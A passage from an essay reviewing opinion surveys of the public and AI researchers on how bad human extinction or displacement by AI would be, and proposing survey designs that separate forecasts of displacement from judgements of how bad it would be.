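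The description of a wonderful future gave participants new information, and it had the largest effect. Similarly, among the 183 Americans in the first study, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Someone who calls extinction "not so bad" may just be pessimistic about the future if humanity survives.

But in that version the researchers also told participants that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which the plain version didn't mention. Some of the effect could come from that sentence, and many successionists would deny that this loss would follow if AI took our place. The company researcher who told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on in AI systems was saying more or less the opposite. It would be interesting to know how participants would have answered if they had been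 told that AIs would preserve human knowledge and culture.

In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because the question is hard and partly because most people haven't thought about it much. If so, someone who seems indifferent to AI replacing humanity may lack a settled opinion rather than be hiding successionist values.

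The people devoted to reducing existential risk had presumably thought about it a lot, and most of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The difference between their two percentages was not statistically significant, but there were only 65 answers. Perhaps reflection made their views firmer, or perhaps people who already felt this way took up the cause. AI researchers who have spent years thinking about displacement might also have steadier opinions than the public, whether they think it would be good or bad, but this study can't confirm that.

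### The people who ranked extinction differently

The percentages from Schubert and colleagues exclude the participants most relevant to finding people who would welcome a world without humans. A person who thinks such a world would be better than ours wouldn't rank C last, and so would never reach the question about differences.

In the plain version, 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans and 34% of the Oxford students did not give the expected ranking. Some may have ranked the outcomes backwards by mistake, and others may have thought surviving a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would be worse than dying in one that killed everybody, so they were not necessarily all pro-extinctionists.

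But carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the students' answers. When the researchers described a wonderful future, the proportion of students who gave an unexpected ranking fell from 34% to 15%, even though they had more text to misread. At least some of the students seem to have judged extinction by the future they thought it would prevent, so those who appeared not to mind humanity's disappearance may have disliked where they thought humanity was heading.

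### The Blue Rose poll on futures run by AI

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the results in *Building an unpopular world* on 28 November, the same week as the chief executives' argument about handover.

| Opinion, as Teslo summarizes it | Share | What a respondent might have to guess |
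|---|---|---|
| Opposes legal rights for AI | 72% | Whether the AI can feel anything |
| Wants humans to make all major decisions | 68% | How well AI would make them |
| Views an AI-run future negatively | 67% | How the AI treats people and how it came to power |
| Rejects a world without work | 65% | Who gets the money |
| Rejects living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | What the AI wants |
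| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% | How likely AI is to do harm, and what good it would do |
| Wants no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% | Whether humans could control them |

Teslo calls the results "a rejection of AI gone right". She argues that the poll was about the hopeful futures companies offer as the reward for a safe transition, so people weren't objecting to a catastrophe. She points out that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the probability of human extinction above 10%. On the companies' own view, then, they are asking people to accept a one in ten chance of dying for a future that most of them don't want.

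Teslo's argument works only if respondents pictured a future in which the AI is benevolent and people's lives go well. In her summary of the survey questions, none specifies either condition. The phrase "a world run by superintelligent AI" describes only who is in charge. People who build AI may imagine a kind superintelligence when they talk about such a future, but respondents could easily have imagined something else, perhaps from films. If they assumed the AI would be cruel or incompetent, they were rejecting a future in which AI had gone wrong.

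Teslo thinks people reject these futures because they sense that they would lose control and the leverage that their labor and place in institutions now give them. The 68% who want humans to make all major decisions could be evidence for this, but some of them may want humans in charge only because they expect AI to make worse decisions. The pollster could separate these groups by adding to the description that everyone is safe, prosperous and free to live as they like, and that the AI has governed well for a century. If 67% still viewed the future negatively, Teslo would have strong evidence that people value self-government for its own sake. If only 30% did, much of the opposition would have come from a forecast that life under AI would go badly.

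If everyone answered every question, at least 14% of respondents (59 minus 45) rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say that no superintelligent agents should exist. They may want superintelligence as long as humans remain in charge of it, though some may have been unsure. By the same arithmetic, at least 9% viewed an AI-run future negatively but did not say they would push the button. Perhaps they think such a future is unlikely, or want new medicines enough to take the risk.

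The button question seems to measure opposition to AI most directly, but it's the worst at separating forecasts from valuations. Ana's answer could change from no to yes if new evidence raised her forecast of displacement enough, even if her valuation of it stayed the same.

The poll also doesn't show how many Americans are successionists. The 33% who didn't view an AI-run future negatively include anyone who had no opinion, and humans could survive and live happily in a future run by AI. On the question about work, for example, 15% were unsure and only 20% welcomed a world without it. Teslo compares that 20% with the 23% of Americans who said in a separate Pew poll that they wanted the United States to take over Greenland.

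In another survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that AI and robots did almost all paid work and to say what they would want in that world. According to The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, they wanted the gains from AI to be shared broadly and equally. So when people reject a world without work, some may be picturing a few rich owners of robots and many poor people. They might feel differently if they were told that everyone would have a good income, although others would presumably still miss having a job.

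### Optimism about AI alongside fear of superintelligence

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found that 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be harmful, while 17% thought it would be beneficial. In the same report, 44% of people were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic.

The technology policy think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), accused Blue Rose of leading with the alarming number and burying the balanced one. It called the superintelligence question "a science-fiction hypothetical" and the optimism question a measure of actual public sentiment. ITIF also objected to a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested on respondents, which said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It said this figure has no credible basis and that Blue Rose used it to see how far it would move voters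 toward Democratic candidates.

The complaints about the advertisement and about which number came first both seem fair. But a hypothetical question measures how bad people think a described future would be, rather than the public's mood. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of them must have been optimistic about AI and also thought that a superintelligent one would be harmful, since 44% and 69% add up to 113%. Those answers are consistent for someone who thinks superintelligence would be terrible but doesn't expect anyone to build it.

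Those people would look unconcerned in a poll that asked only about optimism, and a pollster might mistake some of them for people who wouldn't mind being displaced. The question about harm also mixes values with forecasts, because calling a superintelligent AI "harmful" is partly a prediction about what it would do. A successionist who expected it to kill everyone could honestly call it harmful to humans and still be glad that it existed.

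### Handing over power for a good cause

One poll found more support for AI rule. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in autumn 2025 and reported that 41% would give AI power in government. According to The Washington Times (2025), 55% of conservatives, 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals supported letting AI control most policy decisions. In the whole sample, 36% would let AI determine the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech and religious practice.

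The sample was young, which may explain some of the difference from the Blue Rose poll, but wording could matter too. The pollsters also asked about putting AI in command of the world's most powerful armed forces so that wars would kill fewer people, and 35% approved. That figure may overstate support for disempowerment, because the question gives people a reason to say yes, and respondents may have been thinking more about the lives saved than about who would command the armies.

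The question also specifies only the purpose of the handover, not whether the AI would succeed or whether humans could ever take the weapons back. Two people with the same values could therefore answer differently, one refusing because they expected the AI neither to end war nor to return control on request, and the other approving because they expected both. The second person wouldn't be approving of disempowerment, since humans could cancel the arrangement they had in mind.

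### The Future of Life Institute's volunteers

A much older survey had more respondents than either of these polls and covered more of the relevant questions. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote it to accompany his book *Life 3.0* and posted it on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with risks from advanced technology. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 people's answers. Anyone could take part, and people who visit such a website or have just read a book about superintelligence are far from a random sample of the public, so the wording of the questions is more useful than the percentages.

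Tegmark asked, "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI?" after a short, balanced introduction that gave a reason for each answer. The reason for "yes" was that intelligence has produced everything we love about civilization, so more of it could be better still, and the reason for "no" was that superintelligent machines might end up controlling us and have goals unlike ours. People who answer "no" could be forecasting that the machines would take over, or they could be saying that they wouldn't want superintelligence even if it obeyed us.

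Another question was "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" This is closer to a conditional question because respondents have to suppose that superintelligence exists. It also covers handover directly, since respondents could say that the machines should be in control. But the answers don't measure how bad respondents think AI control would be. Two people could prefer human control, one because they think AI control would be a disaster and the other because they think human control would be slightly better.

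The survey also covered whether people wanted an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilization should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Tegmark could have combined the answers to distinguish kinds of successionist. Someone who wants life to spread through space, conscious or not, has different reasons for accepting AI successors than someone who mostly wants more happiness.

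Finally, people chose among 12 scenarios from the book. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a few lines. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people view this as a good thing. Teslo's summary of the Blue Rose items includes no stipulation of this kind, although telling respondents that the inhabitants approve might also push them to approve. In "Libertarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully thanks to property rights, though Torres would doubt that this could last.

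The scenario in Tegmark's book closest to successionism is "Descendants", in which AIs replace humans but give us a graceful exit, and we see them as worthy heirs, as proud parents might see a child who outdoes them. Even in a representative sample, though, the number of people who picked it as their favorite wouldn't show how many found it acceptable. Someone who picked "Libertarian Utopia" might like "Descendants" almost as much, or might consider it the worst possible outcome. Tegmark would have had to ask people to rate every scenario to find out.

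In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults in which three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI. That sample is smaller but much better for estimating public opinion. However, support for regulation depends on both how likely people think harm is and how bad they think it would be, so this result is weaker evidence about their values than answers to some of the 2017 questions could be.

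### Robots that seem exactly like us

Whether people would accept AI successors depends partly on what kind of minds they think the successors have. A survey question can stipulate that the successors have minds like ours, but respondents may not treat them accordingly. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments about robots that seem indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. It focuses on how customers and employers will treat such robots, and most of its scenarios involve service workers.

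In the first experiment, 204 people watched a video of a very humanlike robot head and then saw a picture of either a current humanoid robot or a human. The researchers told some of those who saw a human that it was a human and the rest that it was an advanced robot. People felt less comfortable about interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, even though the photographs came from the same set, but they preferred it to today's robots.

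In later experiments, people tended to deny that the perfect robots had qualities that are hard to observe, such as consciousness, a soul, empathy or the ability to experience meaning, and this explained their discomfort. They seemed to deny these qualities because they believed robots lack a biological origin. When the researchers described the robots as capable of consciousness, people became more comfortable but still worried about blurring the line between humans and machines.

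De Freitas and colleagues say that people aren't judging the robots rationally and deny them capabilities "as it suits them". This seems too harsh a description of everyone who doubted that the robots were conscious. A machine could look and talk exactly like a person and have no experiences, and plenty of philosophers take that possibility seriously. Someone who hears that a robot is indistinguishable from a human and replies that it has no feelings might just be answering a question about consciousness that the description left open.

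In the sixth experiment, when people read that the robots worked in hazardous environments, they became less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. This result is harder to explain away, because a dangerous job doesn't make a worker less able to understand injury. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. They compare it to an earlier finding that people think kangaroos suffer less when someone labels them as food.

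This matters for conditional questions because respondents may adjust their beliefs about AI minds to suit the conclusion they want. Someone who hates the thought of being replaced could decide that the replacements have no inner life, and then give that as the reason for objecting. Dev would have dropped his objection once scientists settled the matter, but a real person who raised the same objection might keep finding new reasons for doubt. None of the six experiments was about replacement, so it is a guess that their results apply to it.

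Telling people that an AI is sentient might still make them more willing to grant it legal rights. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, surveyed 3,500 Americans across 2021 and 2023, and 38% supported legal rights for AIs stipulated to be sentient. In the Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, so at most 28% supported them. The stipulation may explain part of this gap of at least ten points, but the surveys were years apart and opinion could have turned against AI in between. A fair test would randomly assign the two wordings to people in the same survey.

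### No direct survey about replacement

Nobody seems to have published a survey on how bad it would be if digital minds replaced humans. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes close. It surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts disagreed in their forecasts of whether the welfare of these minds would be positive or negative overall, but they did not judge a world without humans.

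Specialists disagree about whether digital minds would have lives worth living, so ordinary respondents are unlikely to all assume the same thing. That is a good reason to specify the successors' welfare in any future survey.

A researcher could adapt the design that Schubert and colleagues used by asking participants to rank three futures. In the first, humans stay in charge and live about as well as they do now. In the other two, everyone freely stops having children and the last humans die content. Conscious AIs with good lives then live on and preserve human knowledge and culture in the second future, while nobody is left in the third. Someone who ranked the second future above the first would be a successionist by any reasonable definition. Someone who ranked both the second and third above the first would prefer that humans die out whether or not anything replaced them.

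The researcher would also need a rating for each future, since people who rank the human future highest might think the AI one is nearly as good. It would be worth reminding half the participants to think about the long term, to see how many still gave the same kind of answer.

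## Surveys that separate likelihood from badness, and surveys that mix them

A survey that asked people to rank those three futures would show who welcomes AI successors, but not who expects them. Ben, who thinks displacement is fairly likely and hardly minds it, would give the same ranking as someone who shares his values but expects little progress in AI. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to ask each person both how likely displacement is and how good or bad it would be.

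### How a split design works

In a split design, the researcher writes one description of an outcome, such as "AI systems make all the important decisions, and humans can't take back control". Respondents say how likely this is by a certain date. In a separate item, they suppose that it has happened and say how good or bad it is. Both items have to use the same description, because if people forecast "AI taking over" and then rate "AI running things well", their answers are about different futures.

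The researcher then keeps each person's two answers together and chooses a cut-off on each scale, which sorts people into four groups.

| | Bad if it happens | Not bad if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Expects displacement and fears it | Expects displacement and doesn't mind, or is glad |
| **Unlikely** | Would hate displacement but doesn't expect it, like Ana | Wouldn't mind displacement but doesn't expect it |

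People who answer "likely and not bad" are the group to look for, because a low forecast can't explain their calm. Those who answer "unlikely and not bad" may have the same values, and evidence of AI progress could move them into the first group. Until then, their forecast is enough to explain why they aren't worried.

Researchers need to choose the cut-offs carefully. Ben's forecast is 40%, so a cut-off at 50% would put him among the people who think displacement is unlikely, although a 40% chance of catastrophe would terrify most people. Plotting each pair of answers as a dot on a chart avoids this problem. Varying the order of the two questions would also help, in case people who have just called an outcome terrible lower their forecast of it to comfort themselves.

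Not everyone in the "likely and not bad" group is a successionist. In the description above, humans are still alive and may be doing very well, so the group would include people who like the idea of a handover but would be horrified by extinction. To find successionists, a researcher would need a second pair of items about a future with AIs and no humans.

### German opinions of 71 things AI might do

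Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) collected similar pairs of answers in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, but to study how perceived risks and benefits affect people's acceptance of AI. They surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, which ranged from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity".

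People rated every statement on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers call expectancy, and on another from "negative" to "positive", which they call valence. People also rated personal risk and usefulness. The researchers dropped a fifth scale, for harm to society, because the answers were almost the same as those for personal risk.

They converted all the scales to run from −100 to +100. If the six points are evenly spaced, they fall at −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100, so nobody could give a neutral answer. The table shows the average ratings of some statements related to displacement.

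| In ten years, AI… | Expectancy | Personal risk | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −43.4 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | +39.3 | −42.8 |
| makes political decisions | −17.0 | +62.8 | −50.2 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +33.6 | +52.8 | −28.7 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | +51.0 | −37.1 |
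| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | +49.0 | −22.3 |

An expectancy of +18.1 is close to +20, the mildest way of saying that something will happen, so on average people leaned slightly towards expecting AI to escape human control within ten years. It does not mean that they saw an 18% chance of it. They leaned about as slightly against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Both valence scores are between −20 and −60, so people thought the outcomes were bad but mostly didn't rate them close to the worst.

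The average rating for AI destroying humanity is surprisingly mild. German respondents rated criminal misuse of AI much worse, at −66.1 on average. They also rated AI making political decisions slightly worse than AI destroying humanity, though that difference could be due to chance. If the ratings reflected how bad people think each outcome would be, Germans would consider criminal misuse of AI worse than the destruction of humanity, which seems implausible.

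Many people probably judged the statement without supposing that the outcome had happened, and a statement that seems far-fetched may not upset anyone much. The risk ratings fit this explanation, since people saw more personal risk in AI administering justice (+64.6) than in AI destroying humanity. Speed may also have contributed, since the median participant finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings even if the personality questions took no time. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as quick heuristic evaluations rather than careful assessments.

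Across the 71 statements, however, average expectancy and average valence were almost unrelated (r = 0.054). Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the differences in valence between statements. So although people's ratings of extinction look suspiciously mild, they weren't generally rating things as better just because they thought them unlikely.

Someone writing a hypothetical about AI successors might describe them as conscious to make replacement more acceptable, as it would for Dev. This could have the opposite effect on other respondents. Many Germans disliked the idea of a conscious AI when asked to rate it, and some may dislike the idea of being replaced by one even more.

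### What the averages can't reveal

Brauner and colleagues drew a chart with four sectors: positive and expected, positive and unexpected, negative and expected, and negative and unexpected. These resemble the four groups in a split design, but each dot on the chart shows the average ratings of a statement, not one person's answers. AI that humans can no longer control is in the "negative and expected" sector, but some respondents could still have found it both likely and welcome.

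About 232 people rated each statement, since 1,100 people gave 15 sets of ratings each, spread over 71 statements. Suppose that 8% of the people who rated uncontrollable AI, or about 19 of them, gave it a valence of +60. This is similar to the 7 to 9% of participants who told Coleman and colleagues that human extinction would be good. If everyone else averaged −55, the overall average would be exactly what the researchers found:

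0.08 × 60 + 0.92 × (−55) = −45.8

The average could also be −45.8 if everybody disliked the idea, so we can't tell from the average whether 19 people welcome the loss of human control or none do.

Counting the positive ratings would help, but it wouldn't show whether the people who gave them expected the outcome. Suppose that a proportion L of people think an outcome is likely and a proportion N think it's not bad. The proportion who think both could be anything within these limits:

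from L + N − 100% (or 0, if that is negative) up to the smaller of L and N

If 60% of respondents think AI will escape human control and 8% wouldn't mind if it did, the group who think it likely and not bad could be anywhere from 0% to 8% of the sample. To find the group's actual size, we need to know how each respondent answered both questions.

The researchers put their raw data online, so anyone can count the pairs. But in a small group, mistaken answers can easily outnumber real ones. If 60% of the 232 people expected AI to escape control and 5% of those misread the valence scale, about seven people would wrongly end up in the "likely and not bad" group. Brauner and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

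Checking whether the same people also welcomed the destruction of humanity would be one way to catch mistakes. But only about 46 participants would have rated both statements, because each person saw 15 randomly chosen statements.

The question also covers only ten years, so someone who expects AI to replace humanity in 2060, and looks forward to it, would correctly answer that it won't happen in that time. The phrase "destroys humanity" doesn't specify what comes afterwards, and a successionist who pictured an empty planet would dislike that outcome as much as anyone.

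### Expecting good AI doctors and wanting human ones

A more recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), has pairs of items about AI taking over particular jobs. It tested whether people's opinions change when they read about AI in language that makes it sound human, and found little or no immediate effect among 815 Americans with no background in computer science.

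Participants chose between two statements about the next 10 to 20 years, either that human doctors would still be better at managing medical treatment or that AI systems would be as good or better. They then said whether they would still want a human doctor or would "rather have my medical treatment managed by an AI system". They answered similar questions about teachers, and they could always say they were unsure.

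Before reading articles on language models, roughly 39% of participants who gave a definite answer thought that AI would be at least as good as human doctors, but only about 11% would rather have an AI in charge of their treatment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% expected AI to match doctors but did not prefer it for their own treatment.

The gap doesn't show how much they would mind AI doctors. Someone who thinks an AI will be exactly as good as a doctor has no medical reason to switch, and may choose the human out of habit. A person can also prefer a human doctor but be content with an AI one. It would be more informative to ask people to suppose that AI doctors save more lives than human doctors, and then to rate a world in which all doctors are AIs.

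Hou and colleagues also asked about disempowerment, but only as a forecast. Participants rated how much they agreed, for instance, that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. If they had also rated how bad that would be, the study would have measured the likelihood and badness of losing control separately.

Another group of 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their average rating of AI's impact on society then became 0.4 points more negative on a five-point scale. The articles probably changed what these readers expected AI to do rather than what they cared about. But a question about AI's "impact on society" combines the two, so a researcher who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which had changed.

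### What AI researchers said about extinction

The best-known survey of AI experts has the same ambiguity in some places and nearly removes it in others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and the journal version appeared in October 2025.

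About half the researchers said how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. In one scenario, powerful AI systems with misguided aims would leave people with less say in decisions. It ranked tenth for extreme concern, far behind deepfakes and other false information. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use these results to separate how disastrous a scenario is from how likely it is.

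They also asked every participant to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing"), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, "human extinction").

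Each participant also answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions had no scale from good to bad.

| Question | Number who answered | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
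| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The median answer was 5% for "extremely bad" impacts and 5% or 10% for the extinction questions, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may therefore have been extinction or something similar. That seems reasonable for the typical researcher, but the medians can match even if a few respondents gave very different answers to the two kinds of question.

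### How a successionist would answer

A successionist who thinks there is a 40% chance of AI replacing humanity can simply answer 40% to the extinction question. The question about good and bad impacts is much harder for them to answer, because the researchers list human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

A successionist could ignore the example and count that 40% as "extremely good". Another could accept the example and put the 40% under "extremely bad", perhaps because the question is about the impact on humanity, and extinction is bad for humanity even if the universe is better off. A third might regard the AIs as humanity's children and count their success as human flourishing.

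The hypothetical researchers below are all certain that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The last column gives the lowest probability each could be assigning to good outcomes that involve extinction or disempowerment.

| Invented researcher | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely bad" | Either kind of good | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks displacement is unlikely and terrible | 2% | 2% | 90% | 0% |
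| Thinks displacement is fairly likely and terrible | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Successionist who ignores the example | 40% | 5% | 90% | 30% |
| Successionist who accepts the example | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Supporter of a handover who opposes extinction | 40% | 5% | 90% | 30% |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

smallest overlap = chance of extinction or disempowerment + chance of a good impact − 100%, or 0 if that is negative

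Someone who gives 40% to extinction or disempowerment and 90% to good impacts has assigned 130% in total, so at least 30% must have gone to futures in both categories. This person thinks that at least some futures in which humans die out or lose control are good.

Subtracting the "extremely bad" answer from the extinction answer would be easier but less reliable. A researcher who gave 40% for extinction and 5% for "extremely bad" might have put the other 35% under "on balance bad", which would suggest an unusual view of extinction but still a negative one.

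A successionist who accepts the scale's example gives the same answers as someone who dreads displacement, so the formula can't tell them apart. It also can't distinguish a successionist who ignores the example from a supporter of a handover, because the extinction questions combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts could fix both problems in a future survey by asking about extinction separately and removing the examples from the scale.

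### Comparing each researcher's answers

Up to 2,637 participants answered both the question about impacts and one of the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues report the results for each question but don't compare each person's two answers. Their anonymized data are public, so anyone could make that comparison. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the data in December 2024, and its open-source code should make this easier.

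The published percentages are only weak evidence that some researchers think extinction or disempowerment would not be extremely bad. More people gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment than to "extremely bad" impacts, but the design of the questions could also explain this gap. The extinction questions explicitly mention disempowerment, which could lead people to think of more ways for things to go wrong. And people who have to divide 100% among five options may put a little in each and have less left for the last one, "extremely bad".

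Another mismatch is that participants assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist when they judged its impact, but not when they estimated the chance of extinction. Suppose a successionist thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 40% chance that they replace us if they do. The successionist would answer 20% to the extinction question, and the smallest possible overlap would drop from 30% to 10%. The comparison would therefore miss some successionists.

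The comparison could also produce false alarms. A researcher might fear that terrorists will use a much weaker AI to design a virus that kills everyone, but be optimistic about high-level machine intelligence if we live to see it. This person could give 40% to extinction and 90% to good impacts without thinking that extinction would be good. The 661 participants who answered the question about human inability to control advanced AI would be less likely to have terrorists in mind, so the comparison is probably most trustworthy for them.

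Even a careful analysis would produce a list of people to interview, not a count of successionists. But it would take little effort, and finding a few dozen researchers with large overlaps would be more direct evidence of successionist values in the field than anecdotes from parties and conferences. Finding hardly any would be weaker evidence that such values are rare, because the analysis would miss successionists who accepted the example.

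The forecasts are three years old, and many participants have surely changed theirs. Grace (2025) says in *FAQ* that she ran another survey in 2024 and that its results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog did not list them in May 2026. The age of the data matters less than usual for this comparison, because people probably change their minds more slowly about whether extinction would be bad than about when AI will be able to do their jobs.

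### How much the wording changes the forecast

A split design is only as good as its likelihood item, and small changes in wording can greatly change estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues mention an extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI in two formats. Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million when they saw example odds of rare events.

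The wording of a question also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks, so the gap of about 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. The second group had just thought about specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have affected their answers.

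The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some participants named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a fixed year. For machines that can do every task, the forecast was 17 years when participants named a year and 34 years when they gave probabilities.

Answers to the extinction questions shifted less, but not always in the expected direction. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should be no more probable than extinction from any AI-related cause. Yet 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment from loss of control, compared with 47% for any AI-related cause. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference could be chance. If it's real, naming a vivid cause may have made the outcome easier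 to imagine.

Some AI researchers think the whole survey leaned towards alarm. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they objected to how the questions were framed and to AI Impacts having received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. Neither objection shows that any particular number is wrong, but Grace and colleagues themselves found framing effects, which are a good reason not to treat 5% as a precise measurement.

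This makes fixed cut-offs in a split design look rather arbitrary. A person who gives 5% in one format might give 0.00001% in another and so, without having learned anything, move from the group that takes displacement seriously to the group that dismisses it. Researchers could instead give everyone the same format and check whether some of the people with the highest forecasts also have unusually mild views of how bad displacement would be. If the wording raises everyone's forecast by a similar factor, their order stays the same.

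Comparing each researcher's answers is more sensitive to how the questions are worded, because the overlap depends on the exact probabilities given. If the extinction question leads people to give higher probabilities than the question about impacts does, someone who dreads extinction could seem slightly in favor of it. Large overlaps would therefore be much stronger evidence than small ones.

### The argument over the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

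People sometimes disagree about whether a number is a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In 2025, it gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. One expert might be certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose it, and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both could answer 23%, although only the first expects a split vote.

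A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no way to derive probabilities from these answers. The Institute then changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, and it matters for the four groups because someone who predicts that 60% of panelists will choose a scenario hasn't said that the scenario is likely. That answer therefore can't be the forecast half of a pair.

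Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that panelists had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower. That is a fair defense of the question, but it means two people who chose "slow" could have expected very different amounts of progress. If panelists were asked how good or bad the "slow" scenario would be, their answers would be just as hard to interpret, since one person might rate the scenario as written and another the stagnation they expected.

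The panel has since answered more concrete questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Because the question defines the event by deaths and damage, without a word like "catastrophic", people with opposite opinions of AI can forecast the same thing.

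The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists in an earlier survey assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Any question about overall impact mixes forecasts with value judgments.

Since the Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, it could put the two halves of a split design in separate surveys. In the first, it could describe a future in which AI systems make all major decisions, defining it as precisely as it defined the harm event, and ask panelists how likely it is. A few months later, it could ask the same panelists to suppose that this future had arrived and rate how good or bad it would be. By then most of them would probably have forgotten their exact forecasts, and would be less tempted to make the two answers consistent.

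## Double crux conversations about AI displacement

A split design can show that someone expects displacement and doesn't mind it, but it can't show which of those two opinions their position on AI policy depends on. One way to find out is to ask what would change their mind about the policy. Double crux is a method that two people who disagree can use to work this out together.

Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. Sabien (2017), then an instructor there, gave the first full public account of it in *Double crux*. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. In Sabien's example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes,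 and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would switch sides on uniforms after changing their mind about this, they have found a double crux, and they can investigate how students judge each other instead of repeating their opinions.

### How the conversation runs

1. The two people state their disagreement as precisely as they can, and define any vague terms.
2. Each lists what their own belief rests on, preferably before hearing the other's list.
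3. They test each item by asking the person who named it, "If this were false, would you change your mind?"
4. If the answer is yes, they ask whether the other person disbelieves the item, and would switch sides if it turned out to be true.
5. If so, the item is a double crux. They treat it as the new disagreement and start again.

Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, gives a deliberately silly example in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because it causes cancer. Alex loves tea and thinks the cancer claim is crazy. A facilitator asks Barbra whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer, and she says yes. The facilitator then asks Alex to ignore how unlikely the claim seems and say whether he would turn against tea if it did cause cancer. He says he would, so whether tea causes cancer is their double crux.

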